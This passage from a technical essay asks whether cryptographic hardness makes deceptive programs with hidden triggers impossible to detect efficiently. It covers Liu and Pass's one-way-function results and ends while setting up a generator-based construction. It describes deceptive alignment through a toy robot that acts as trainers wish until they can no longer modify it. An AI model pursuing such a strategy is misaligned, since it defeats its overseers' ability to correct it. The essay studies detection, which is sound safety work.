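# What cryptographic hardness implies for detecting simple programs with concealed goals

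## What does it mean to detect a concealed goal in a short program?

A program with a concealed goal does what its users want on the inputs they try, but does something else on some input they have not tried. Detecting one means telling it apart from a program that does what its users want on every input. In computer security, the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and researchers usually assume that a person planted it. AI safety researchers worry that a training process could produce such a program without anyone intending it.

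Detecting a concealed goal looks like a problem cryptographers have studied for decades, in which an observer with limited computing time has to tell apart two things that differ. In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass connected cryptography to short programs by proving that one-way functions, the basic object of cryptography, exist exactly when it is hard on average to work out how short a fast program for a given string can be. Their result does not directly imply that nobody can reliably spot a bad goal in a short program, because finding the shortest program for a string is a different task from judging a program you already have.

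### Programs and goals

A program here is a finite string of bits that a fixed machine runs, taking an input and returning an output. Its length is its number of bits. The choice of machine matters little because a program for one general-purpose machine can run on another through an interpreter, which adds a fixed number of bits. Short programs can still be hard to understand. There are 2^300 strings of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a program of that length can run for a very long time and do complicated things.

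Saying when a program has a goal is harder. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a definition that looks only at behaviour. They compare two descriptions of the same system. Described as a device, the system is a rule that maps what has happened so far to the next output. Described as an agent, it is a goal (a function that scores outcomes) plus the assumption that the system mostly picks actions that serve the goal. Each description assigns a probability to the outputs that the observer saw. Write M_d for the probability under a weighted mixture of devices and M_g for the probability under a weighted mixture of agents. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

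P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

A falling stone counts as a device because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo counts as an agent because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal, while a mechanical description of the network is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers.

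One test of the definition used a triangle that moves around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description fitted much better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by more than 900 to 1. In another run, the triangle set off toward one balloon but turned to a different one before arriving. Describing it as an agent with a single goal fitted that path worse than describing it as a device, but describing it as an agent that may switch goals fitted far better than either. The steps before the turn gave no evidence of the second goal, which is the basic difficulty with judging goals from behaviour.

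On a rival view, whether a program has a goal depends on its internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it does no such search. This view is arguably closer to what people mean by a goal. But the harm a program does depends on its outputs, and behaviour is easier to define exactly, so this section uses the behavioural sense.

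An honest program pursues the intended goal on every input. A deceptive program behaves like an honest one on the inputs an examiner tries but pursues a different goal on at least one other input, called a trigger.

### Where the worry comes from

Hubinger and colleagues described one way a deceptive program might arise, which they called "deceptive alignment". Their toy case is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the trainers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, the trainers fix it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it can go to B in the other three. A robot that knows all this does better by its own objective if it acts as the trainers want until they can no longer modify it.

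They list three conditions for this to happen: the system's objective must extend past the next modification, the system must have some model of the objective it is being selected for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. The definition of a deceptive program above requires none of these. A program with a crude date check, which goes to A before a certain day and to B afterwards, counts just as much as a system that meets all three conditions. The definition is deliberately broader because the origin of a trigger makes no difference to an examiner who cannot find it.

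The worry also depends on the length of the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume at one point that training reaches an objective more easily the fewer bits it takes to write down. Under that assumption, training has to rule out every wrong objective that is shorter than the right one, and the number of these can grow exponentially with the length of the right one. If the intended goal is complicated, training can reach a great many simpler goals more easily, and some of them may agree with the intended goal on all the training data.

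### What the examiner has to work with

"Detection" covers at least four tasks, and an impossibility result for one of them may leave another wide open.

| Task | What the examiner has | What the examiner must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Static detection | The code | Is the program deceptive? |
| Testing from outside | The chance to run the program on chosen inputs, without seeing the code | Is the program deceptive? |
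| Run-time detection | The code and one given input | Is this input a trigger? |
| Detection with the training record | The code and the history that produced it: data, earlier versions, random choices | Is the program deceptive? |

Running a program without reading its code is unlikely to expose a rare trigger. If a program takes 100-bit inputs and misbehaves on exactly one of them, chosen at random, then an examiner who makes q different tests finds it with probability q/2^100. At a billion tests a second, trying every input would take about 40 trillion years. Choosing the tests carefully doesn't improve the odds, because each harmless answer rules out one input and gives no clue about which of the others is the trigger.

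An examiner who has the code can run any test an outside tester can, and can also read the code. In the grid example, the code might contain a line that compares the run number with two, and a reader would want to know why. Static detection is therefore never harder than testing, but the question is whether code can be written so that reading it helps no more than testing. Run-time detection doesn't require the examiner to search for a revealing input, because the inputs come from the program's actual use. A training record may also contain evidence that is missing from the finished program, such as when a second goal appeared.

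### The vocabulary of cryptography

An algorithm is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the length of its input. The algorithm may make random choices. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method is efficient because it takes about n² steps, but trying every n-bit password is not, since it takes up to 2^n steps.

A one-way function is efficient to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it with noticeable probability on random inputs, where "noticeable" means at least one over some polynomial in the input length. The textbook candidate takes two large random primes and multiplies them; inverting it means recovering the primes from the product. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999), in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function*, write the success of an inverting algorithm A as

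Pr[f(A(f(X))) = f(X)],

where X is a random input. So A succeeds if it finds any input with the right output, even if it is not the one that somebody started from. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from random. This is a much stronger requirement than passing the usual statistical tests. Linear congruential generators, a classical method for producing random-looking numbers, pass many of those tests, but there is an efficient test that their output fails. If there is a one-way function f that permutes the n-bit strings, we can use it to build a generator whose seed is a pair of n-bit strings, x and r. The output is f(x), then r, then one more bit, the parity of the bits of x at the positions where r has a 1. The first 2n bits are perfectly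 random. They completely determine the last bit, because f(x) determines x, but Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that no efficient algorithm can guess that bit from the others noticeably better than a coin flip. The output is one bit longer than the seed, and repeating the construction adds as many bits as needed. Håstad and colleagues showed how to build a generator from any one-way function, and the converse is easy to prove, so pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do.

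A distribution is samplable if an efficient algorithm can draw from it. Examples include the products of two random thousand-bit primes and the programs made by filling a blank in a fixed template with 128 random bits.

The advantage of a detector is how much more often it flags deceptive programs than honest ones:

advantage = Pr[flag | deceptive] − Pr[flag | honest].

A detector that flags 70 per cent of deceptive programs and 10 per cent of honest ones has an advantage of 0.6. A detector that flags every program has an advantage of zero, even though it catches all the deceptive ones.

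Three priors, which are rules for weighting programs before seeing any evidence, also matter because some people hope that such a rule would favour honest programs. The simplicity prior gives more weight to shorter programs, typically 2^−ℓ for a program of ℓ bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The circuit-size prior gives more weight to programs with smaller circuits. A circuit is a fixed, loop-free arrangement of logic gates that takes a set number of input bits. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, gives more weight to programs that are both short and fast.

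### Detection is hard even without cryptography

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

No algorithm can always determine whether a program has a trigger. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program *a* and input *i*, whether *a* ever halts on *i*. Given any *a* and *i*, we can build a program *t* that takes a number *x* and runs *a* on *i* for *x* steps. If *a* has halted by then, *t* pursues another goal; otherwise it pursues the intended one. So *t* has a trigger exactly when *a* halts on *i*, and an algorithm that could always detect triggers would also solve Turing's problem.

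Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, applied Rice's theorem to the question of whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a given standard on all inputs. Their remedy is to require systems that always halt. Halting alone is not enough, because the program t above halts on every input and the question about it is still undecidable. The problem becomes decidable if the length of the inputs is also limited. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use this limit in the earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, where they point out that if inputs have L bits and the system always halts, an examiner can check all 2^L of them. For realistic L, however, there are far too many inputs to check.

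Rice's theorem is also limited in other ways. It covers only a program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a question about the description itself, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states, is decidable. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is honest. There are finitely many programs of at most 1,000 bits, so a table with the right verdict on each of them exists. The theorem does rule out a single method that produces such tables for every length, but that is not the problem an examiner usually faces.

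Circuits are a better model of that problem, since a circuit has a fixed input size and always finishes. Suppose there is an efficient way to judge whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The question is then whether any n-bit input makes the circuit misbehave. This question is in NP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that anyone can check efficiently. Here the proof is an input that triggers the misbehavior, and anyone can check it by running the circuit on that input and judging the output. The question is also NP-complete, so an efficient method for answering it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

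The proof starts from satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Given a formula φ with n variables, build a circuit that reads its n input bits as an assignment and evaluates φ. If φ comes out false, the circuit takes the honest action. If φ comes out true, it takes the other one. The triggers of the circuit are exactly the satisfying assignments of φ. For instance, let φ be

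(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃).

Two of the eight possible inputs, 101 and 010, are triggers. Adding the clause (not x₁ or x₂) rules out 101, and adding (x₁ or not x₂) rules out 010, so the new circuit is honest on all eight inputs. Anyone can check this by trying every input when there are only three variables. With thousands of variables, an efficient method that always gave the right answer would prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently, which few complexity theorists expect.

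The same hardness applies to neural networks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows how to turn a formula with m clauses into a small network that takes one real number per variable. On inputs of zeros and ones, the network outputs the number of satisfied clauses, and rounding any other input to zeros and ones never lowers the output. If the network then subtracts m − 1 from this output and replaces negative results with zero, the final output is zero for every input when the formula has no satisfying assignment, and reaches 1 for some input when it has one. Deciding whether any input produces a nonzero output is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

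Wurm also classifies a harder problem, which concerns backdoors triggered by a patch, a few fixed pixel values that force one classification whatever the rest of the image shows. The examiner must decide whether any patch makes the network give the attacker's answer for all images. The "for all" condition moves the problem up one level in the polynomial hierarchy, to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. On standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm could solve it, even with instant answers to satisfiability questions.

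The circuit case and the program case are two ends of one scale. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers a small network that runs repeatedly on its own output, where the difficulty of verifying the network depends on how many rounds it may run. With a tight limit on rounds, verification is at the level of NP. With a looser limit, it rises to NEXP, where even checking a proposed answer can take exponential time. With no limit, it is undecidable.

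An examiner might try to understand a program's mechanism instead of searching for triggers. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this is for multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest common neural networks. They showed that deciding whether a network contains a subnetwork of at most a given size that reproduces its behaviour by itself is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs at once. Restricting the all-inputs problem to shallow networks does not make it easier. The difference between the two problems is an obstacle for anyone looking for triggers, because an explanation that is faithful on the examined inputs may fail on the triggers.

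The hardness depends a good deal on the exact question the examiner asks, and some weaker questions are easy. The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds a subnetwork sufficient for one input, along with one neuron whose removal breaks it, though the subnetwork may include many unnecessary neurons. Local questions are not always easier than global ones. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that, for certain probabilistic explanations in terms of input features, the global version takes polynomial time while the local version is NP-hard even for decision trees.

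### Worst cases and typical cases

These are all worst-case results. They show that, assuming P ≠ NP or something similar, no efficient method gets every instance right, but an efficient method could still get nearly every instance right. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses such results to argue that nobody will find a general procedure for certifying AI systems, but acknowledges that they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

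A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solvable in many practical cases. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve large instances of it, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using the same solvers for some of their interpretability problems. They chose worst-case analysis because so little is known about which networks come up in practice, and they think the mixed record of current interpretability methods points to real difficulty there too. They may be right, but their evidence for this is experimental, and their theorems don't establish it.

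Average-case hardness depends on how instances are drawn. Finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial, because half of all whole numbers are even, but finding a factor of a product of two large random primes is believed to be hard. Average-case hardness also comes in degrees. A problem is mildly hard on average if every efficient algorithm errs on at least a 1/polynomial fraction of inputs. For inputs of a thousand bits, that might be one in a thousand, which an examiner could tolerate. One-way functions require much more hardness, since every efficient inverter must fail on nearly all random inputs.

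A result that should trouble an examiner would therefore, unlike those in the previous section, describe two samplable distributions, one of honest programs and one of deceptive programs, and show that every efficient detector has an advantage close to zero in distinguishing them. Cryptographers have tools for proving such results, including obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that little can be learned from their text. Wurm observes that the two kinds of result are independent, since a problem can be complete for a high complexity class and still have plenty of easy instances, and the existence of a backdoor that no efficient detector can find implies nothing about the worst case. There is also no known way to derive one kind from the other. If P = NP, one-way functions don't exist, but nobody has proved that P ≠ NP implies they do.

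## What did Liu and Pass prove about one-way functions and short descriptions?

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a theorem about average-case hardness, the kind that should trouble an examiner. It links one-way functions to the problem of computing K^t, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string within t steps. In symbols,

K^t(x) = min { |Π| : U outputs x within t(|x|) steps when it runs Π },

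where U is a fixed general-purpose machine and |Π| is the length of the program Π in bits, including any data it contains.

A string of a million zeros has a very low K^t, because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. The first million binary digits of π also have a low K^t if t leaves enough time to compute them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. Without the time limit, no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every string. The limit makes a brute-force search possible, which runs every program of up to about n bits for t steps and keeps the shortest one that outputs a given n-bit string. That takes around 2^n runs, and Soviet researchers in the 1960s already studied the problem as one that might require brute force.

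The proof relies on two facts. First, every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits, for some constant c, because a program can contain the string and print it. Second, few strings have a much shorter program, because there are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs with fewer than n − k bits. So at most a 2^(−k) fraction of n-bit strings have K^t below n − k.

### The theorem

For every constant ε > 0 and every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1+ε)n, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average over uniformly random n-bit strings.

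Written out, mild hardness means that there is one polynomial p for which every efficient algorithm H satisfies

Pr[H(x) = K^t(x)] < 1 − 1/p(n)

for all sufficiently large n, where x is a random n-bit string. The theorem doesn't establish that K^t is hard or that one-way functions exist, only that both are true or both are false.

Liu and Pass proved a stronger result. If K^t is mildly hard for even one polynomial t, then one-way functions exist. If one-way functions exist, then K^t is mildly hard for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1+ε)n, even for algorithms whose answers may be off by d log₂ n bits, for any constant d. So if the problem is hard with a time limit of n^100 steps, it is also hard with a limit of 1.1n steps, and if the exact answer is hard to compute, so is an approximate one.

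### Turning hard descriptions into a one-way function

The function f takes a number ℓ between 1 and n + c and a string of n + c bits. It runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Inverting f on the pair (ℓ, z) therefore means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints z within t(n) steps.

Anyone with an efficient inverter can use it to compute K^t(z). They run the inverter on (ℓ, z) for each ℓ from 1 to n + c, run each program it returns to check that it outputs z, and report the smallest ℓ that works.

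This would always give the right answer if the inverter never failed. But an inverter for f only has to do well on random outputs of f, which aren't uniformly random strings because strings with short programs come up far more often than others. An inverter might succeed on nearly all outputs of f and still fail on a large share of uniformly random strings.

A counting argument excludes this. Suppose K^t(z) = w. Then f outputs (w, z) whenever ℓ happens to be w and the first w bits happen to form a shortest program for z. Since w is at most n + c,

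Pr[f outputs (w, z)] ≥ 1/(n+c) · 2^−w ≥ 2^−n / ((n+c) · 2^c).

A uniformly random string equals z with probability 2^−n, and f produces z with its correct length with probability at least 2^−n/((n+c)·2^c). So if the procedure for K^t errs on a fraction δ of all n-bit strings, the inverter must fail with probability at least δ/((n+c)·2^c). If c = 10 and n = 1,000, for example, (n+c)·2^c is about a million, so an inverter that fails once in a billion tries would give the right K^t for all but about one string in a thousand.

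So if K^t is mildly hard, every efficient inverter for f fails at least a 1/polynomial fraction of the time. That makes f only a weak one-way function, but Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that applying any weak one-way function to many independent inputs at once gives a strong one. If an inverter treats each copy separately and succeeds on each with probability 0.99, it succeeds on all of 1,000 copies with probability about 0.00004. Yao proved that an efficient inverter can't avoid this drop by attacking the copies jointly.

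The inverter returns a program as well as a length, so Liu and Pass get the same equivalence for finding a shortest fast program. Finding the program is therefore hard on average exactly when computing its length is.

### Turning a one-way function into hard descriptions

If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators. One such generator might stretch 500-bit seeds into 1,000-bit strings. The seed and the generator's code together describe the output, so K^t of the output is at most 500 plus a constant, as long as t allows enough time to run the generator. A truly random string of 1,000 bits almost certainly has K^t close to 1,000. An efficient algorithm that computed K^t correctly for every string could therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, which no efficient algorithm can do. Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai, and later Eric Allender and colleagues,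 had already used this argument to show that K^t is hard to compute in the worst case if one-way functions exist.

The argument fails for an algorithm that may make mistakes. The generator has at most 2^500 outputs, and there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, so an algorithm could be wrong on every output and still be right on all but a 2^−500 fraction of strings. Mild hardness requires mistakes on a much larger fraction.

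Liu and Pass repaired the argument with generators whose outputs are not so rare. An entropy-preserving generator stretches its seed by only O(log n) bits, and its output keeps all but O(log n) bits of the seed's entropy. Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread; for a uniformly random n-bit string it is n bits. In the simplest case, no two seeds give the same output. If the seeds have 980 bits and the outputs have 1,000, the outputs make up about one in a million of all 1,000-bit strings. An algorithm that is wrong on fewer than one string in two million can then be wrong on at most about half of the outputs. It gives a K^t of about 980 for the rest of the outputs but nearly 1,000 for most random strings, so it breaks the generator.

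The generator's code adds a constant to the 980, and at this size the constant might be larger than the gap of 20 bits. But a gap of γ log n bits exceeds any constant once n is large enough. In the general proof, a generator turns n-bit seeds into m-bit strings, where m is about n + γ log n. For large n, every output has K^t below m − (γ/2) log n, while all but a 1/n^(γ/4) fraction of random m-bit strings have K^t of at least m − (γ/4) log n. The distinguisher compares the algorithm's estimate of K^t with m − (3/8)γ log n, halfway between these bounds. It still works if the estimate is off by (γ/8) log n bits, so the theorem also covers approximate answers.

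The remaining task is to build such a generator. If the one-way function f is a permutation, the textbook construction works because its output contains f(x) and a random string, which together determine the seed. Other one-way functions may map many inputs to the same output, and then f(x) loses information about x. If every output has roughly 2^r preimages, hashing recovers most of that information. The generator outputs about r bits of a hash of x, about n − r bits of a hash of f(x), and O(log n) bits that are hard to guess from the rest.

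An arbitrary one-way function may have some outputs with two preimages and others with billions. Liu and Pass sort the inputs into n classes by how many preimages their outputs have, with the number doubling from each class to the next. At least one class must contain at least 1/n of all inputs. The generator's seed includes a guess at which class that is, so nobody needs to know the right one in advance. When the guess is wrong, the output may be easy to recognise, so this is not a pseudorandom generator in the ordinary sense. When the guess is right and the input x is in the class, the output looks random to within 1/n² and keeps its entropy. That is enough for the proof, because a good algorithm for K^t would distinguish these outputs from random strings with an advantage of at least 1/n².

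One more change lowers the time limit to (1+ε)n. A generator might need n^10 steps, and then its outputs would have low K^t only for larger t. The final construction therefore copies most of the seed to the output and applies the slow generator only to a short piece at the end, so it runs in n + O(√n) steps. The logarithm of the short piece's length is still a constant fraction of log n, so the stretch remains large enough.

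### Nearly every string is almost incompressible

Leaving aside the constant c, an algorithm that ignores its input and always answers "n" is within d log n bits of K^t on all but a 1/n^d fraction of strings. This follows from the counting fact above. For example, when n = 1,000 and d = 2, at most about one string in a million has K^t below about 980, so the answer "1,000" is within about 20 bits for all the others. Liu and Pass credit this observation to Boris Trakhtenbrot, who surveyed the early Soviet work.

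This is compatible with the theorem because mild hardness requires very few errors. In the 2020 proof, p(n) is 2n^(2(α+γ+1)), where α measures the generator's loss of entropy and γ is at least 8, so the exponent is at least 18. At n = 1,000, the corresponding error rate, 1/p(n), would be at most one string in 2 × 10^54. The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee this rate at any particular length, and the best algorithm may well err far more often. Still, an examiner could tolerate errors at the rate the proof gives.

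The theorem is therefore about small differences in description length among almost incompressible strings, and it doesn't cover highly structured ones. Fewer than one 1,000-bit string in 2^700 has a description shorter than 300 bits, so an algorithm could be wrong about all of these with almost no effect on its average accuracy. If the allowed error grows faster than log n, approximating K^t on uniformly random strings is easy whether or not one-way functions exist.

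The examiner already has the program, and learning that no shorter program behaves the same way would not reveal whether that behaviour includes a trigger.

### Larger gaps on other distributions

The gaps can be much larger if the strings are not uniformly random. Ilango, Ren and Santhanam (2021), in *Hardness on Any Samplable Distribution Suffices*, consider K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, with no time limit. They show that one-way functions exist if and only if, on at least one samplable distribution, it is hard to tell strings with K at most s from strings with K at least s + Δ, where s is at least some fixed power of n and Δ grows faster than log n. If one-way functions exist, then for every ε > 0 there is a samplable distribution on which no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than a coin flip at telling strings with K below n^ε from strings with K close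 to n.

Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, uses a simple hard distribution. Half the time it outputs a uniformly random n-bit string, and half the time it outputs what a generator produces from a seed of at most n^(1/3) bits. For strings of a million bits, the seeds have at most 100 bits. An algorithm that estimated K even roughly would break the generator, because it could separate the two cases by checking whether its estimate is below √n, here 1,000. Zimand concludes that every efficient compressor must fail, on more than one draw in a hundred, to produce a program within c·log² n bits of the shortest, for some constant c.

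The converse is more surprising, because K is uncomputable and candidate one-way functions usually come from problems in NP. Let D(x) be the probability that the sampler outputs x. If D(x) is high, x has a short description, namely its position in a list of the sampler's outputs ordered by probability. If D(x) is low, K(x) is usually high, because few strings have low K, so the ones with low D(x) have little total probability. For most strings from the sampler, K(x) is therefore within O(log n) bits of log(1/D(x)). Earlier work by Russell Impagliazzo with Leonid Levin and Michael Luby implies that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can estimate D(x) for most x, at least for infinitely many lengths. At those lengths, the estimate would also give an approximation of K(x) for most samples.

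*The program is still there* (2026) gives a version for fast programs. If one-way functions exist, there are samplable N-bit strings that all have a fast program of about √N bits, but no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding one as short as N/2 bits. For a million-bit string, a fast program of roughly 1,000 bits exists, but an efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding even one of 500,000 bits. The difficulty is entirely in finding the program, and if P = NP, an efficient algorithm can find the shortest fast one.

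These results are closer to the examiner's problem than the 2020 theorem is, because they describe two samplable distributions that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. But the distributions differ in whether their strings have short descriptions, and neither kind of string is a program with a goal. A further argument would have to connect the difference in description length to a difference in behaviour.

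Liu and Pass (2023), in *One-way Functions and Hardness of (Probabilistic) Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity...*, point out that in the large-gap results, the problem can be hard only if the sampler is already a one-way function, so those results don't help build one from scratch. They return to the exact problem and show that for K^t, with sufficiently large polynomials t, hardness on some samplable distribution implies hardness on uniformly random strings. Their result assumes that some problem solvable in exponential time needs exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits may guess. Complexity theorists call this a derandomization assumption because it implies that algorithms can do without some of their random choices.

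The proof reuses the function f from 2020. The counting argument for f only needs the distribution to give each string x a probability of at most a polynomial times 2^−K^t(x). If an efficient sampler gave some string x a higher probability, x would be one of relatively few such strings, and a random hash function could be used to describe it in fewer than K^t(x) bits. That would be a contradiction, except that a program for x would also have to contain the hash function. The extra assumption removes the need for the random hash. Without the assumption, the equivalence still holds for *probabilistic* K^t, a variant in which the program may depend on a long random string that doesn't count towards its length.

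Other problems characterise one-way functions too. Ilango and colleagues prove a version for circuit size on certain distributions. Liu and Pass (2021), in *On the Possibility of Basing Cryptography on EXP ≠ BPP*, prove one for Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Impagliazzo and Levin had shown in 1990 that one-way functions exist exactly when universal extrapolation, the task of continuing the output of any efficient random process, is infeasible.

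### A version that is NP-complete

According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), it was still an open question in October 2026 whether computing K^t is NP-complete. Deciding whether K^t(x) is at most k is in NP, because anyone can check a short enough program by running it, but the usual methods for proving NP-completeness have not worked.

Liu and Pass (2021), in *On One-way Functions from NP-Complete Problems*, got around this by adding a second string, z. The conditional complexity K^t(x | z) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps when it can look up any position in z. For every polynomial t(n) ≥ n² and a suitable polynomial length for z, deciding whether K^t(x | z) is below a given bound is NP-complete. The same problem is mildly hard on average over uniformly random instances if and only if one-way functions exist.

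The NP-completeness proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain every element. It replaces each element with a long random string and joins these strings to form x. Each set becomes a list of the random strings for its elements, placed at a random position in a very long string z. A program that contains the positions of the sets in a cover can copy x out of z, and it needs about log n bits for each position. A program without those positions has no time to search z, and it can't contain x itself without becoming very long. The length of the shortest program therefore shows roughly how many sets the smallest cover needs. The proof requires programs that can jump directly to any position in z, and Liu and Pass leave open whether the result holds for Turing machines, which have to move along a tape.

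Even with one problem that has both properties, closing the gap between worst-case and average-case hardness requires a proof that an algorithm for random instances of the problem would yield one for all instances. The 2021 result shows that such a proof is exactly what cryptographers need to derive one-way functions from the assumption that some problem in NP has no efficient algorithm, a goal that dates to Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's 1976 work.

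### Starting from the worst case

Worst-case hardness results, like the ones for finding triggers in circuits, would matter more to an examiner if cryptographers could turn worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. K^t is one of the more promising problems for attempting this. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2018 that, for a version with a large gap, worst-case hardness implies a form of average-case hardness. But his result applies only to *errorless* algorithms, which may answer "don't know" on a few inputs but must never be wrong.

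Hardness against algorithms that never give a wrong answer is much weaker than what the 2020 theorem needs, because a one-way function must also resist algorithms that are occasionally wrong. For example, almost no random logical formulas with n variables and 1,000n clauses of three variables each are satisfiable, so an algorithm that always answers "unsatisfiable" is nearly always right. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that does as well without ever giving a wrong answer.

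In *On One-way Functions and the Worst-case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2023) found the first variant of the K^t problem whose worst-case hardness is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. The problem is to decide whether K^t(x) is small or close to n, but only for strings where K^t(x) − K(x) is at most a constant times log K(x), so that removing the time limit shortens the description very little. This restriction excludes the strings on which the 2020 procedure for K^t errs. There are few such strings, so anyone with unlimited time could list them and describe each by its place in the list, which gives them all a lower K than a typical string. However, K is uncomputable, so no algorithm can check in general whether a string satisfies the restriction.

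Liu and Pass (2025), in *Hardness Along the Boundary*, replaced the restriction with one that uses time-bounded complexity. Their boundary problem has two time limits, t₁ and a longer one, t₂. For 1,000-bit strings, the task is to separate these two groups:

- strings with no program of 998 bits or fewer within t₂ steps;
- strings with a program of 998 bits or fewer within t₁ steps, but none of 990 bits or fewer within t₂ steps.

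This is hard in the worst case for all polynomials t₁ and t₂ if and only if one-way functions exist. The key step in the proof is to show that an efficient sampler assigns noticeably higher probability than uniform sampling does to every string on which the 2020 procedure fails. Such strings have fast programs of fewer than n − log n bits, so they are in neither group.

This equivalence needs a strong and rather unusual derandomization assumption, except for probabilistic K^t, where it needs none. The assumption posits a hierarchy of functions, each hard even for nondeterministic algorithms with much longer running times than the last. In a 2026 follow-up, *One-Way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass prove the equivalence without any assumption for *randomized* K^t, where a single program that may flip coins must output x with high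 probability. For ordinary K^t they need only a much weaker, standard assumption, that some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits. Researchers already use this assumption to argue that every efficient randomized algorithm has an efficient deterministic counterpart.

It is unclear how much of a restriction the boundary is. It makes no difference for satisfiability. Suppose an algorithm can tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones in which some assignment satisfies all but log n clauses. To test any formula, replace its clauses one at a time with clauses that are always true, and run the algorithm after each replacement. An unsatisfiable formula must pass through the range where the algorithm works before it becomes satisfiable, so the algorithm will detect it. Liu and Pass credit this argument to Johan Håstad and note that it applies to most natural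 optimisation problems. The argument doesn't work for K^t with two time limits, because changing a string to raise its complexity under t₂ may first push its complexity under t₁ over the threshold, which changes the right answer.

Without the boundary, worst-case hardness has so far given weaker tools. In *Cryptographic Implications of Worst-Case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu, Mazor and Pass (2026) assume that a gap version of K^t is hard in the worst case, even for polynomial-size circuits, and add a derandomization assumption. They obtain a generator that is secure for some distribution of seeds, though perhaps not one that an efficient algorithm can sample. This is enough for a restricted kind of zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why, but it doesn't give an ordinary one-way function.

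Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, ask a related question, whether the whole polynomial hierarchy must be easy in the worst case if it is easy on average for every samplable distribution. They show that the answer is yes exactly when an efficient algorithm for an easier version of a problem about probabilistic K^t would yield one for a harder version. In both versions, programs can call on a solver for problems in the hierarchy, and the task is to tell whether a string has a description of s bits within t steps or none even slightly longer within a larger time limit. The larger limit is a polynomial in t in the easier version, and only t plus a polynomial in n in the harder one. They also prove that no argument can establish this implication if it would still work after every algorithm was given access to the same arbitrary black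 box, which rules out many standard techniques in complexity theory.

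## Can deceptive and honest programs be efficiently told apart if one-way functions exist?

Liu and Pass's 2020 theorem doesn't by itself apply to detection, because judging whether a program is deceptive is a different task from finding a short program for a string.

Connecting detection to cryptographic hardness requires a reduction, a procedure that turns any good detector into an efficient algorithm for a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. One short reduction starts from a pseudorandom generator.

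### Two families of programs

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches n-bit seeds into 2n-bit strings. For each 2n-bit string y, let P_y be the program that takes an n-bit input x and behaves as follows:

- if G(x) ≠ y, it takes the intended action;
- if G(x) = y, it pursues another goal.

These programs have the same text except for the 2n bits of y. An input x is a trigger for P_y exactly when G maps x to y, so P_y is deceptive if y is an output of G and honest if it isn't.

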